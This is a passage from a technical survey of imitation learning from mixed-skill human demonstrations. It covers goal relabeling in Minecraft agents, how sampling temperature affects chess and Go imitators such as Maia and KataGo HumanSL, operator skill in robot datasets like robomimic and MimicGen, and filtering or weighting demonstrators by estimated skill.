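Gameplay videos don't come with labels for the players' goals, but they do show what the players did next. Goal relabeling therefore uses a description of each segment of play as the goal for that segment, and trains the policy to predict the segment's actions from it. During a game, a user or another program supplies the goal and can keep it fixed. The policy no longer has to infer the goal from its own past actions, so it can't lose track of the goal when those actions leave its context window.

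Deng and colleagues describe two Minecraft policies of this type. GROOT compresses 128 frames of video into a code that serves as the instruction. STEVE-1 is a version of VPT that follows instructions given as text or as 16 frames of video.

GROOT was originally trained on segments of 128 frames and STEVE-1 on segments of random length between 15 and 200 frames, regardless of what the player was doing. If the player finished chopping wood and opened the inventory halfway through a segment, the goal covered both activities. Deng and colleagues retrained the two policies on segments that ended where the prediction error jumped. They also used records of game events, because crafting an item involves no abrupt mouse movement that would reveal a change of activity.

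On a benchmark of twelve short tasks, GROOT's performance improved by an average of 63.7% and STEVE-1's by 52.1%. These are averages of relative changes, so tasks with low starting scores have a large effect on them. GROOT's success rate rose from 30% to 80% on one task but fell from 97% to 88% on another. When a planner chose a series of goals for longer tasks, the gains were 11.3% with GROOT and 20.8% with STEVE-1.

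In such a system, the planner decides when to change goals, but simpler rules can also do this. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) describes Voggite, a Minecraft agent that divides a task into stages and treats particular actions as the start of a new stage. It took third place in a competition for Minecraft agents.

### Goal labels at several levels

A single goal label also has to match the timescale of the aim, so *GameHorizon Suite* labels each moment of play at three levels: an operation lasting 1 to 5 seconds, a goal lasting 1 to 2 minutes and a strategy lasting 5 to 8 minutes. A vision-language model first describes the operations, then merges neighboring clips that serve the same goal, and finally merges these longer clips into strategies.

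The researchers tested whether labels for a player's current operation, goal and strategy help predict what the player will do next. Four general vision-language models answered 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. They chose the right future actions 34.6% of the time from the images alone, 34.8% with the operation label added, and 41.8% with the goal and strategy labels as well. When the models had to recognize the current action instead, the operation label raised accuracy from 44.5% to 58.6%, and the goal and strategy labels added only 1.4 points.

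We would expect this if a player's next actions depend on an aim that the screen doesn't show. But one of the four models did no better with all three labels than with images alone, while another improved by 13.5 points. The researchers also did not train the models on the labels, so the result doesn't show how much a cloned policy would benefit from them.

In *AceAction-5M*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to the fixed durations because a range of one to two minutes can split a long aim in two or combine several short ones. Their dataset covers 42 games and about 5,000 hours of play, and they start a new segment when the player's main objective or target changes. They link each task to an ordered list of subgoals and shorter skill instructions, and record where each stage starts and ends.

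The boundaries between goals matter because a policy can also fail by not switching goals. One example is an agent that has to scout a building, fight an enemy and then retreat to recover, but keeps chasing the enemy.

The model that writes their labels processes each recording in windows of up to 128 actions, the same length as VPT's blocks. At each new window, it also receives the last image, skill category and written subgoal from the previous window, and judges whether the player is still pursuing that subgoal, so a subgoal can span any number of windows.

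In an audit of 500 recordings, human reviewers approved the labels in 95.8% of their assessments. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the dataset, so its effect on goal switching is still unknown.

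## How sampling temperature changes whose play is reproduced

Training fixes the probability a policy gives to each action. Its behavior also depends on how the software draws actions from those probabilities, and the main setting for this is the temperature, τ. If the policy has learned to give action a the probability p(a), then at temperature τ it takes that action with probability

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

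At temperature τ = 1, the policy samples from the learned probabilities, so the earlier results about imitating a crowd apply unchanged. Below 1, the most probable action becomes more likely. As τ approaches 0, the probability of taking that action approaches 1, and always taking it is known as greedy sampling. Above 1, rare actions become more common than they were in the data.

Suppose ten players face positions with one right move and four wrong ones. Each player finds the right move 60% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly, so each wrong move makes up 10% of the moves played.

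| Temperature | Right move | Ten right moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 0.006% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 35% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% |

The greedy policy never errs here, although it learned only from people who err 40% of the time. It picks the most common move, as in a majority vote, and the errors are too scattered for any one of them to be chosen.

Greedy sampling also removes the play of people whose aims are in the minority. In the earlier mixture of builders and miners, the ideal imitator first steps towards the trees with probability 70%. A greedy imitator takes that step every time. The step makes it even more likely that the player being imitated is a builder, so the greedy imitator never mines. Mode seeking in training can have the same effect, but a change of temperature can be reversed.

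### Playing above the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Transcendence* whether low temperatures make a chess network stronger than the people it imitates. They trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on human games from the site Lichess between January and October 2023. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. All three limits are below the average Lichess rating of 1525 that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) reported in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. The networks read the moves as text and never saw a board or a player's rating.

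Zhang and colleagues ran the networks at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. They rated each one from 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, which they had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, which is about 500 points above the strongest player in the first network's data and 200 above the strongest in the second's. (Elsewhere in the paper, the first network's rating is nearer 1450.) The third network did not surpass its strongest players.

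Zhang and colleagues prove that such gains are impossible at temperature 1 if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The policy's expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. An ideal imitator that sees the full history can't beat the best expert on average either, whatever the mixture weights, because it plays each game like one person drawn from the crowd.

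At low temperatures, their theory allows large gains when people are good at different things. Suppose there are five specialists and 20 legal moves in every position. Each specialist plays perfectly in a different fifth of positions and at random in the rest, and so finds the best move 24% of the time. In the pooled data, the best move in any position has a probability of 24%, and every other move has a probability of 4%. The greedy policy, which always picks the most likely move, therefore plays perfectly everywhere.

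To find the source of the gains, they took 100 games that the first network had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and compared them using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The lower temperature raised that estimate by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was uneven and exceeded 5 points in some positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment.

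Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, people's moves became less varied as the rating cap rose. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble an error-prone 2000-rated player.

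This explanation is plausible but rests on three datasets, and the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in between occur only once. The paper's theory also shows that variety between people isn't necessary. One player who sometimes moves at random is enough, since the best move is still that player's most common one. Another possibility is that networks of this size, playing without a board, reach a ceiling near 1500. That would also explain why the first two networks finished at about the same level despite a 300-point difference in their data.

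They describe the gain as the removal of errors and say that it gives no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Strength and resemblance in Go

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, asked which way of drawing moves gives the right strength. KataGo is a strong Go program, and its HumanSL network predicts human moves at a rank the user specifies. Hsueh and Ikeda set it to the ranks of three opponents: GNU Go at 8 kyu, and the program Pachi at 3 kyu and at 2 dan. (Smaller kyu numbers are stronger, and dan ranks are above kyu ranks.)

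When the network always played its most probable move, it won 82.5%, 97.5% and 96% of 200 games against the three opponents. When it drew moves in proportion to their probabilities, it won 28%, 38.5% and 24.5%. By the standard Elo formula, the two methods differ by roughly 430 to 750 points, depending on the opponent. An error in the opponents' assumed ranks would change how well each method fits the target rank, but it wouldn't explain the gap between them.

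They then raised the probabilities to a power between 1 and 2, which is the same as sampling at a temperature between 1 and 0.5. These tests used 100 games per result and a small correction to the probabilities, described below.

| Way of drawing moves | GNU Go, 8 kyu | Pachi, 3 kyu | Pachi, 2 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | 76% | 94% | 84% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 67% | 79% | 72% |
| Temperature 0.83 | 51% | 73% | 48% |
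| Temperature 0.95 | 36% | 49% | 36% |
| Temperature 1 | 31% | 37% | 29% |

A win rate near 50% means the network plays at its assigned rank. Reaching that rate took a sampling temperature of 0.83 against two opponents and 0.95 against the third. Hsueh and Ikeda found no rule that predicts the right temperature.

They explain the strength of always playing the top move as a majority vote. If six of ten players find a winning move and four play a losing one, the greedy policy always plays the winning move. They say proportional sampling is too weak because the network may have learned imperfectly and because a single terrible move can lose a game. The second reason can't be enough by itself, because real players also lose games that way and a perfect imitator would do so just as often, so the network's own errors have to add to the human ones.

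A similar problem occurs in chess. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,483 games between 2,412 people and versions of a network trained on human games. A version that searched ahead for longer in positions where people would think longer came within 49 Elo points of its opponents' level on average. The versions without search, including one that sampled at temperature 1, matched their opponents' strength much less closely.

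Researchers usually measure how closely a network's play resembles people's by how often its most probable move is the one the person played. Hsueh and Ikeda illustrate a weakness of this measure with a position where eight of ten players choose one move and two choose another. A network that gives these moves probabilities of 80% and 20% scores no better than one that gives them 60% and 40%, since both favor the popular move. They therefore also use likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the moves people played, which is 0.61 for the first network and 0.55 for the second.

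Greedy play also gets a higher match rate. In the same position, a policy that always plays the popular move matches a player 80% of the time. A policy that has learned the true split and samples from it matches 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, even though its moves are distributed exactly like those of the ten players.

Changing the temperature doesn't correct what the network has learned wrongly. Go players tend to reply close to the opponent's last move, and weaker players do so more. Hsueh and Ikeda measured the distance between the two moves as the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance plus the larger of the two. The average was 6.6 for 16-kyu players but 11.6 for the network's sampled moves, and its most probable moves were only slightly closer. Giving extra weight to nearby moves raised the match rate at 16 kyu from 40.0% to 46.8%, and playing strength mostly changed little.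 They had not yet asked people to judge how natural the play looked.

### The ratings of the Maia bots

Maia is a family of chess networks, each trained on human games from one narrow rating range. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, say that every Maia plays above the level of its training games. They compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. Hsueh and Ikeda infer from Maia's published instructions that it plays its most probable move.

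The profile pages of Lichess' *maia1*, Lichess' *maia5* and Lichess' *maia9* have shown these ratings, which change as the bots keep playing:

| Bot | Rating of training players | Rating in rapid games |
|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100s | 1513 |
| maia5 | 1500s | 1662 |
| maia9 | 1900s | 1751 to 1761 |

Lichess rates each speed of play separately, and maia1 was also rated 1432 in blitz and 1582 in classical games, roughly 300 to 450 points above its training players. But maia9 was rated below the 1900s players it trained on, contrary to the team's general statement. The weakest and strongest bots are only about 240 points apart, although their training players are 800 points apart.

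*Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, by the chess blogger jk_182, reports similar results. On 20,552 puzzles, the 1100, 1500 and 1900 networks performed at ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. A puzzle counted as solved if the first move was right. In most positions that jk_182 tried, all the versions preferred the same move.

In both Maia and *Transcendence*, the gain over the training players shrinks as those players get stronger. This may be partly because weaker players often know the good move but play it less reliably. It is probably also because stronger players calculate ahead, which these networks don't do. Hsueh and Ikeda note that networks trained on human moves predict poorly in positions that require reading ahead.

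### When the majority is wrong

Greedy sampling picks the players' most common move, which removes errors only if the players make different ones. Suppose half of them play the same tempting wrong move, 40% find the right one and 10% play something else. A policy that imitates them plays the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and never under greedy sampling.

Real players share errors of this kind. Anderson and colleagues show a position where the Maia networks predict the same tempting mistake for players rated up to about 1500. A greedy policy trained on games by 1100-rated players would make that mistake every time, though some of those players avoid it. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, reports that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time.

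A greedy policy can also pick a bad move when most players choose well but differ in which good move they play. If 60% of players defend, with 20% choosing each of three equally good moves, and 40% launch the same losing attack, the greedy policy attacks because that is the most common single move.

A greedy policy can also miss the most popular plan when plans extend over several moves. Suppose 60% of players open with a knight move and then divide equally among three plans, while 40% open with a pawn move and all follow a fourth plan. The fourth plan is twice as popular as any other, but a greedy policy opens with the knight because it compares single moves, and it ends up with a plan that only 20% of players chose.

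A policy without memory can lose its plan while crossing an open field, for instance on a trip from a mine to fetch wood. If most recorded players there were walking to their houses, a greedy policy always turns towards the house, but at temperature 1 it sometimes gets back to the mine. Lowering the temperature can also help the policy stick to one plan. In the wood-and-stone game, if 51% of players chop and 49% dig, the memoryless policy makes the tool that needs eight pieces of one material in about 11% of episodes at temperature 1 and in all of them under greedy sampling. However, its success rate with the tool that needs three pieces of each material falls from 89% to zero.

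In some games, a player can lose just by being predictable. If rock is the most common choice in rock-paper-scissors, at 40%, a greedy imitator always chooses rock, and an opponent who notices will always choose paper.

### A player assembled from many

If training went well, a greedy policy always makes the move that real players chose most often in that situation, but its whole game may still match no real player's. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the most accurate recent chess model matches 57.1% of human moves in blitz games. If matches were independent from move to move, a person would follow the model's choices for thirty moves in a row about once in twenty million attempts. Part of the mismatch exists because, as Johnson notes, the same player may choose differently in the same position depending on mood or opponent.

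A greedy policy takes actions that people actually took, but in a combination that no one person would produce. A policy that averages actions may instead do something nobody did, such as steer into an obstacle that every driver avoided. The greedy policy also loses variety, and in a game without randomness it will repeat itself exactly whenever its opponent does.

Whether this consensus is better than the people behind it depends on what they disagree about. Chess players nearly all want to win, so choosing the most common move mostly removes errors. Players in a Minecraft archive also differ in what they are trying to do, so the consensus determines the goal too, and the most common choice need not be a skillful one. Recorded players there did nothing in 35% of frames. If doing nothing is the most common action in a given situation, a greedy policy trained on all the frames will do nothing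 there.

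## Mixed-skill operators in robot demonstration data

The makers of robot datasets know who recorded each demonstration, so researchers can remove the less skilled operators' demonstrations and measure what changes. This is harder with a web archive, which rarely identifies its less skilled contributors. In most robot datasets, a person steers a robot arm by remote control (teleoperation) while software logs every command.

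Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran an early and detailed version of the test in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, whose data and code are known as robomimic. Six people used smartphones to control simulated arms while watching a video stream. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and the paper calls these groups "better", "okay" and "worse". Each person recorded 50 demonstrations of a task. For comparison, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of the same task.

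The tasks included moving a drinks can between bins (Can), fitting a square nut over a rod (Square) and passing a hammer between two arms (Transport). Pairs of operators recorded the Transport demonstrations together. The team trained a plain cloned policy, which uses only the current observation, and a recurrent policy, which keeps a short memory in an internal state carried from step to step. The table gives success rates for policies that received exact object positions.

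| Task | Experienced only, no memory | Experienced only, memory | Six operators, no memory | Six operators, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 95.3% | 100% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Square | 78.7% | 84.0% | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Transport | 17.3% | 71.3% | 11.3% | 65.3% |

On Can and Square, the six-operator dataset was 50% larger than the one-operator dataset but never produced a better policy. Giving the policy memory closed much of the gap between the two. On Square, memory added 25 points with six operators and 5 points with one, and Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that memory matters more when several people supply the data. Transport was an exception, with memory adding 54 points in both cases. When the policies saw camera images instead of object positions, however, memory helped more with the six-operator data on all three tasks.

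We would expect this if memory lets a policy infer whom it is imitating, but the comparison may not isolate memory. In the paper, the objective for plain cloning is squared error, while the standard recurrent policy outputs a mixture of Gaussians, which can represent several choices at once. When the team made the recurrent policy output a single action, its success on the six-operator data dropped, by as much as 58% of its former value on Transport. Some of the apparent benefit of memory may therefore come from avoiding action averaging.

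### Adding weaker demonstrations to good ones

The first comparison mixes up the number of people with their skill, because the six included beginners and the lone operator was experienced. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore also trained on each skill group separately, with 100 demonstrations per group, and on pairs of groups. These are the results for Square:

| Training data | Demonstrations | No memory | Memory |
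|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the worst operators' recordings to the best ones lowered the score of the policy without memory by 12 points and raised the score of the policy with memory by 7. Policies trained on 200 recordings from one experienced operator still scored at least 10 points higher than those trained on any 200-recording mixture.

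*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi et al., 2022) is about compatibility between different people's demonstrations. This section uses a simple definition, under which two people's demonstrations are compatible if pooling them gives a better policy than either set alone. By that definition, the "worse" and "better" recordings were compatible for one policy and incompatible for the other, so compatibility depends on the learner as well as on the two people.

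The pooled policy also did better than an even mix of weak and strong operators would suggest. It succeeded 73.3% of the time, whereas a policy that imitated a weak operator in half of its attempts and a strong one in the other half might be expected to succeed about 53% of the time, the average of 39.3% and 66.0%. This is probably because the weak operators also completed the task. They took longer, and operators at that level missed grasps and moved less smoothly, but a policy that imitated them perfectly would still get the nut onto the rod. The policies probably failed because they had too few examples to copy accurately, and more examples help even when they come from clumsy operators.

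Slow operators also have more influence on training than fast ones, because the loss sums over steps and their demonstrations are longer. On Square, an average demonstration lasted 185 steps in the "better" group, 265 in the "okay" group and 357 in the "worse" group. Each group supplied the same number of demonstrations, so the least skilled third of the operators supplied 44% of the training signal and the most skilled third 23%. Web video has the same bias wherever a beginner needs more time than an expert to do the same thing.

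### Offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning could in principle handle demonstrations of mixed quality. Like cloning, it trains on a fixed set of recordings, but it also uses reward labels to estimate how much reward each action leads to, so it can favor the actions that work. Mandlekar and colleagues tried two algorithms in common use at the time, BCQ and CQL, with a reward for completing the task.

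On recordings from partly trained reinforcement learning agents, BCQ lifted a cube in 91.3% of attempts, compared with 65.3% for plain cloning. It did much worse on human recordings. When trained on recordings from six operators on the Square task, BCQ succeeded in 14.0% of attempts and CQL in 0.7%, compared with 52.7% for plain cloning.

The team then built a dataset that should have been easy for an algorithm that made good use of rewards. From each of 100 starting positions, one experienced operator recorded a success, putting the can in the right bin, and a failure, throwing it out of reach. The algorithm would only need to ignore the throws. BCQ succeeded in 44.7% of attempts and CQL in 6.0%, while plain cloning reached 64.0% and the recurrent policy 70.0%. IRIS, which combines reward estimates with memory, did best at 75.3%.

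An ideal imitator would succeed half the time here, because half of the recordings are throws and the starting position gives no clue which kind is coming. It would be wrong to read plain cloning's 64.0% as evidence that the policy had learned to prefer success. The team tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 attempts per test, and reported the best result. If the true success rate is 50% and the tests are independent, the best of 40 will average about 65%. (Choosing the best test inflates the other robomimic figures too, though less so where success is close to 0% or 100%.)

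These algorithms date from 2020 or earlier, so their failure is weak evidence about what newer ones can do. But it shows that good results on recordings from artificial agents may not carry over to recordings of people.

### Three ways in which operators differ

The labels "better" and "worse" in robomimic cover several differences. Operators differ in their errors, such as missed grasps, which nobody would want a policy to copy. They also differ in strategy, such as approaching an object from the left or the right when both work, and in speed, even along the same path.

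If operators' errors are scattered, as in chess, sampling from the cloned policy at a low temperature can remove them. Averaging two operators' strategies may produce a movement that fails, but averaging their speeds gives an intermediate speed, which is usually safe for a robot handling stationary objects.

### Speed

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* that differences in operators' speed are noise that makes training harder. Their policies predict actions in chunks of a fixed length. Suppose two operators move a hand along the same line from A to D. In the time one chunk covers, the fast operator reaches D and the slow one only reaches B. The policy has to predict two different chunks from the same picture.

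Giving every movement the same speed is a poor correction for differences between operators, because some steps need care, such as lining up a plug or pausing while pouring. Stretching every demonstration to the same length also fails, because an operator may be slow in one part of a task and fast in another.

Their own method first trains a small network to predict, from the camera images, how much movement the next chunk contains. The network is trained with squared error, so it learns the average over operators for similar views. The method then adjusts each training chunk to match the prediction. With 24-action chunks, for example, a slow operator who moves 2 mm per action covers 48 mm and a fast one who moves 3 mm covers 72 mm. If the network predicts 60 mm, the method takes the slow operator's next 30 actions and the fast operator's next 20, and interpolates both to 24. The policy then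 trains on the same speed from both operators, while each operator's path is unchanged. To limit the damage from bad predictions, the method always takes between half and one and a half times the usual number of actions.

Shi and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot with four tasks: pouring water, folding shorts, making a sandwich and wiping a table. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success. The policy first trained on a tenth of a collection of about a million recordings, then on recordings of the four tasks. Correcting the speed in both stages raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as training on two and a half times as many recordings in the first stage. The score rose most for pouring water, from 0.20 to 0.32, and least for wiping the table, from 0.66 to 0.70.

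The correction helped more when data was scarce. In a second experiment, the policy had already trained on the whole collection, and the team varied the number of recordings of the final task. With 15 recordings, the correction raised the score for making a sandwich from 0.35 to 0.52. The policy did better with 60 corrected recordings than with 120 uncorrected ones.

These gains come from removing variation in speed, whatever its source. One person's speed also varies from day to day, and Shi and colleagues never compared data from one operator with data from several. They say that differences in path are meaningful strategies worth keeping, but did not test removing them.

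### Path shape

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, tested whether variety in paths helps. They measured only the parts of a demonstration where the robot's hand moves freely towards a target. They resampled each path to 50 evenly spaced points, which removes speed, and then shifted, rotated and scaled it so that only its shape remained. Each path becomes a list of 150 numbers. If λⱼ is the variance of these lists along the j-th independent direction, and pⱼ is that direction's share of the total variance, then

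d = exp(− Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

H = ln d + ln Σⱼ λⱼ

The number d is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3 if it is spread evenly over three directions. The geometric entropy H grows when paths differ in more ways or by larger amounts.

Luo and colleagues generated demonstrations of two simulated tasks, stacking cubes and inserting a peg. A motion planner made the hand pass through an extra point on a circle around the target, and a wider circle gave more curved paths. With the widest circle and the point placed at random angles, H on the stacking task rose from 2.90 to 3.67. With the same angle for every path, H rose only to 3.00, because long detours that are all alike add little variety.

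They then trained a diffusion policy on datasets of 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. As H increased, success tended to rise and then fall. Luo and colleagues think that a little variety teaches the policy to recover when it strays from the usual path, while a lot leaves it unable to tell which approach to take. The best value of H was lower for larger datasets. π0.5, a large policy pretrained on other robot data, got steadily worse on the stacking task as H increased.

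They call the underlying factor task mastery, meaning how capable the learner already is relative to the task's difficulty. Varied paths help a struggling learner but mostly hinder a capable one. Experiments with a real arm fitted this pattern. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety. Success at stacking cubes peaked at an H of about 3.3, but on two easier tasks, putting a toy panda in a basket and opening a drawer, it only fell as variety increased.

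If a learner does worse with more variety, one can always say that it had already mastered the task. Luo and colleagues suggest checking mastery independently by measuring how well the policy does when trained on uniform demonstrations. They criticize two rival measures for reducing a dataset to its covariance, but the measure H also depends only on the covariance. A dataset in which half the paths go left and half go right can have the same H as one whose paths are spread evenly between the two sides, although only the first lacks examples in the middle.

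Even so, the study gives good evidence that variety in strategy can help as well as harm. It is weaker evidence about variety between people, since the simulated paths came from a planner that chose its angles at random. A person's choice of path may depend on something visible in the scene, and a policy could learn to predict that choice.

### When the weaker operator doesn't matter

In the later study *MimicGen*, Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) found much smaller effects of skill. Their system turns about ten human demonstrations into a thousand. It cuts each demonstration into segments, one for each object the robot handles. For a new scene, it moves and rotates a segment for each object so that the hand approaches the object as it did before, joins the segments with straight-line movements, and runs the result on a simulated robot. It keeps the attempt only if the robot completes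 the task.

The team generated three sets of a thousand demonstrations for the Square task, each from ten demonstrations by one operator: a strong operator, one of robomimic's "okay" operators, and one of its "worse" operators. The figures for the strong operator match those of the paper's main experiment, which used robomimic's single experienced operator. The team trained a separate recurrent policy on each set and tested three versions of the task, which placed the objects in progressively more varied positions.

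| Source operator | Original layout | Wider layout | Hardest layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, camera images | 90.7% | 73.3% | 49.3% |
| Okay, camera images | 90.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Worse, camera images | 90.7% | 59.3% | 45.3% |
| Better, object positions | 98.0% | 80.7% | 58.7% |
| Okay, object positions | 95.3% | 82.0% | 60.7% |
| Worse, object positions | 95.3% | 76.7% | 52.7% |

Mandlekar and colleagues describe the results as similar, which is true on the original layout. The gap there is under 3 points with object positions as input, whereas in robomimic the recurrent policy trained on the "worse" group was 27 points behind the one trained on the "better" group. But on the two wider layouts, the weakest operator's data gave the lowest success rate in all four comparisons, and the gap reached 14 points with camera images.

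Generating demonstrations from human ones probably hides much of the difference in operators' skill. The system discards failed attempts, so most of its output comes from the human demonstrations that replay reliably. In one gear-assembly dataset, more than 850 of the 1,000 generated demonstrations came from three of the ten human ones, though the system had tried all ten about equally often. A weak operator's three best recordings may be nearly as good as a strong operator's. With a thousand examples, the policy is also less short of data, and in robomimic clumsy demonstrations seem to hurt most when data is scarce.

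The experiment also trained each policy on only one person's recordings. It shows that a weak demonstrator's recordings can be good enough after heavy selection, but not whether mixing them with a strong demonstrator's would make the policy worse.

### What carries over to web video

The robomimic results make it plausible that footage of mediocre players improves a policy that has enough memory, at least in skills that everyone shares. Walking, chopping wood and opening an inventory work in the same way for novices and experts. Adding the weakest operators also never made the recurrent policy worse on Can or Square, which is a reason not to discard weak players by default. (Methods that select or weight recordings by skill can do better than either extreme, if they can tell who is skilled.)

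The numbers don't transfer to gameplay video. The comparisons between operators involved at most six people, whereas a video archive may contain thousands of players. The operators also used one interface, and the dataset recorded their exact commands. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such robot data with ordinary recordings of people, whose actions researchers must reconstruct. Researchers must also reconstruct the actions in gameplay video, and an inverse dynamics model may make more mistakes on unusual players than on typical ones.

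The rule about mastery also gives no clear prediction for a policy like VPT. Its 70,000 hours of training data suggest that it should tolerate little variety, but it rarely made a crafting table, so it may have mastered little. Correcting for speed would be even harder. Shi and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit fast tasks where timing matters, such as table tennis, and a game with moving enemies has the same problem. Key presses also can't be interpolated.

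The largest difference from game recordings is that the robot operators all had the same goal. A clumsy operator's recording still ends with the nut on the rod, so it adds an example of the task that the researchers test. Even a skilled miner's recording doesn't show how to finish a house. Robot studies can rank operators because the task defines success, but in an open-ended game someone has to choose a task before players can be ranked.

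## Filtering and weighting demonstrators by skill

Once someone has chosen a task and ranked the players at it, they can discard the weaker players' recordings before training. Cloning then works as before, but with different mixture weights. If a filter keeps a fraction kᵢ of demonstrator i's data, that demonstrator's new weight is

wᵢ′ = kᵢ wᵢ / K, with K = Σⱼ kⱼ wⱼ

K is the share of the whole dataset that filtering keeps. The formula also covers weighting, which keeps all the recordings but multiplies the loss on each person's steps by kᵢ. If novices supply 90% of the data and experts 10%, discarding nine-tenths of the novices' recordings raises the experts' weight from 10% to 0.10 / 0.19, or 53%, but removes 81% of the data.

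A policy that sees the full history can quickly undo a partial filter like this one. In the earlier example, one blunder multiplies the odds that the imitated player is a novice by ten, which cancels the filter's tenfold reduction. The probability of a novice is then back at 90%, where it would have started without the filter. This happens unless the filter removes all the novices.

Filtering also can't make the ideal imitator take an action a after history h if no demonstrator ever did, because every πᵢ(a | h) is zero and so is their weighted sum, whatever the weights. Because no kᵢ exceeds 1, filtering can increase a demonstrator's weight by at most a factor of 1/K. A filter that keeps 4% of the recordings can therefore make a behavior at most 25 times as common in the ideal imitator's episodes.

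### Two narrower datasets for VPT

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the VPT policy on two smaller datasets. They filtered the first from the web video by searching titles and descriptions for phrases such as "episode 1", "new world" and "from scratch", and keeping the first five minutes of each matching video. This gave about 3,000 hours, or 4% of the web data. The second dataset was the contractors' house-building recordings. The instructions allowed wooden or stone tools, and many contractors spent the first two minutes making them.

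The table shows how many times as many items the policy collected or made after each kind of fine-tuning, compared with the untuned policy.

| | Early-game web video | House-building contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 | 7 |
| Planks | 6.1 | 59 |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 | 213 |
| All crafted items | 5.5 | 59 |
| Wooden and stone tools | None | Both appeared |

Filtering the web data improved what the policy already did but produced no new behavior. Keeping 3,000 of 70,000 hours can make a behavior at most about 23 times more common in the training data, and the policy's gains were well below that limit. The limit doesn't apply to the contractor data, which was not part of the web data.

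If the figure of 213 is a multiple of the untuned rate of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, the fine-tuned policy made about 40 an hour. That is seven times as many as the contractors made in ordinary play, and more than anyone needs to build a house. The tests lasted an hour and the house recordings at most twenty minutes, so the policy was probably repeating the opening of the recordings. The stone tools are better evidence of progress because making them takes a longer chain of steps.

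The contractors' shared aim, the matching game engine, and the use of their real key presses rather than inferred ones could each explain the gap.

The key presses probably explain little, because the inverse dynamics model had learned from far more play than the team's tests suggested it needed. The game engine mattered more. After a few steps of fine-tuning on house-building, the policies also became much better at predicting the contractors' ordinary play, which suggests they were adjusting to how the engine looks. But the right engine and real key presses weren't enough, because policies trained from scratch on up to 1,000 hours of that play made no crafting tables.

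Fine-tuning the large policy on that ordinary play would have helped isolate the effect of the shared aim, since ordinary play uses the same engine and records real key presses but has no common task. The comparison covers only the house and early-game sets, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Pretraining on the unfiltered web video still helped. Policies pretrained on it and then fine-tuned on the house recordings did far better than policies trained on the recordings from scratch, and they made stone tools only after pretraining on the full 70,000 hours. Fine-tuning seems to have drawn out skills the policies had already learned from the web video.

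### Estimating skill from the recordings

Discarding weak players requires knowing who they are. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* presents ILEED, a method that estimates skill from the recordings. ILEED requires a label for who made each recording, but no skill ratings.

ILEED assumes that there is one best policy π*, which every demonstrator follows imperfectly. Demonstrator i has an expertise ρ between 0 and 1 in state s, and takes action a with probability

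πᵢ(a | s) = ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

|A| is the number of available actions. The demonstrator in effect follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise acts at random. For continuous actions, low expertise widens the spread of the demonstrator's actions around the best policy's choices.

To compute ρ, ILEED learns a list of numbers for each state, describing the skills it calls for, and another for each person, describing their ability at each skill. It multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results and maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts π* and both sets of lists together to maximize the probability of the recorded actions. The agent then plays using π* alone.

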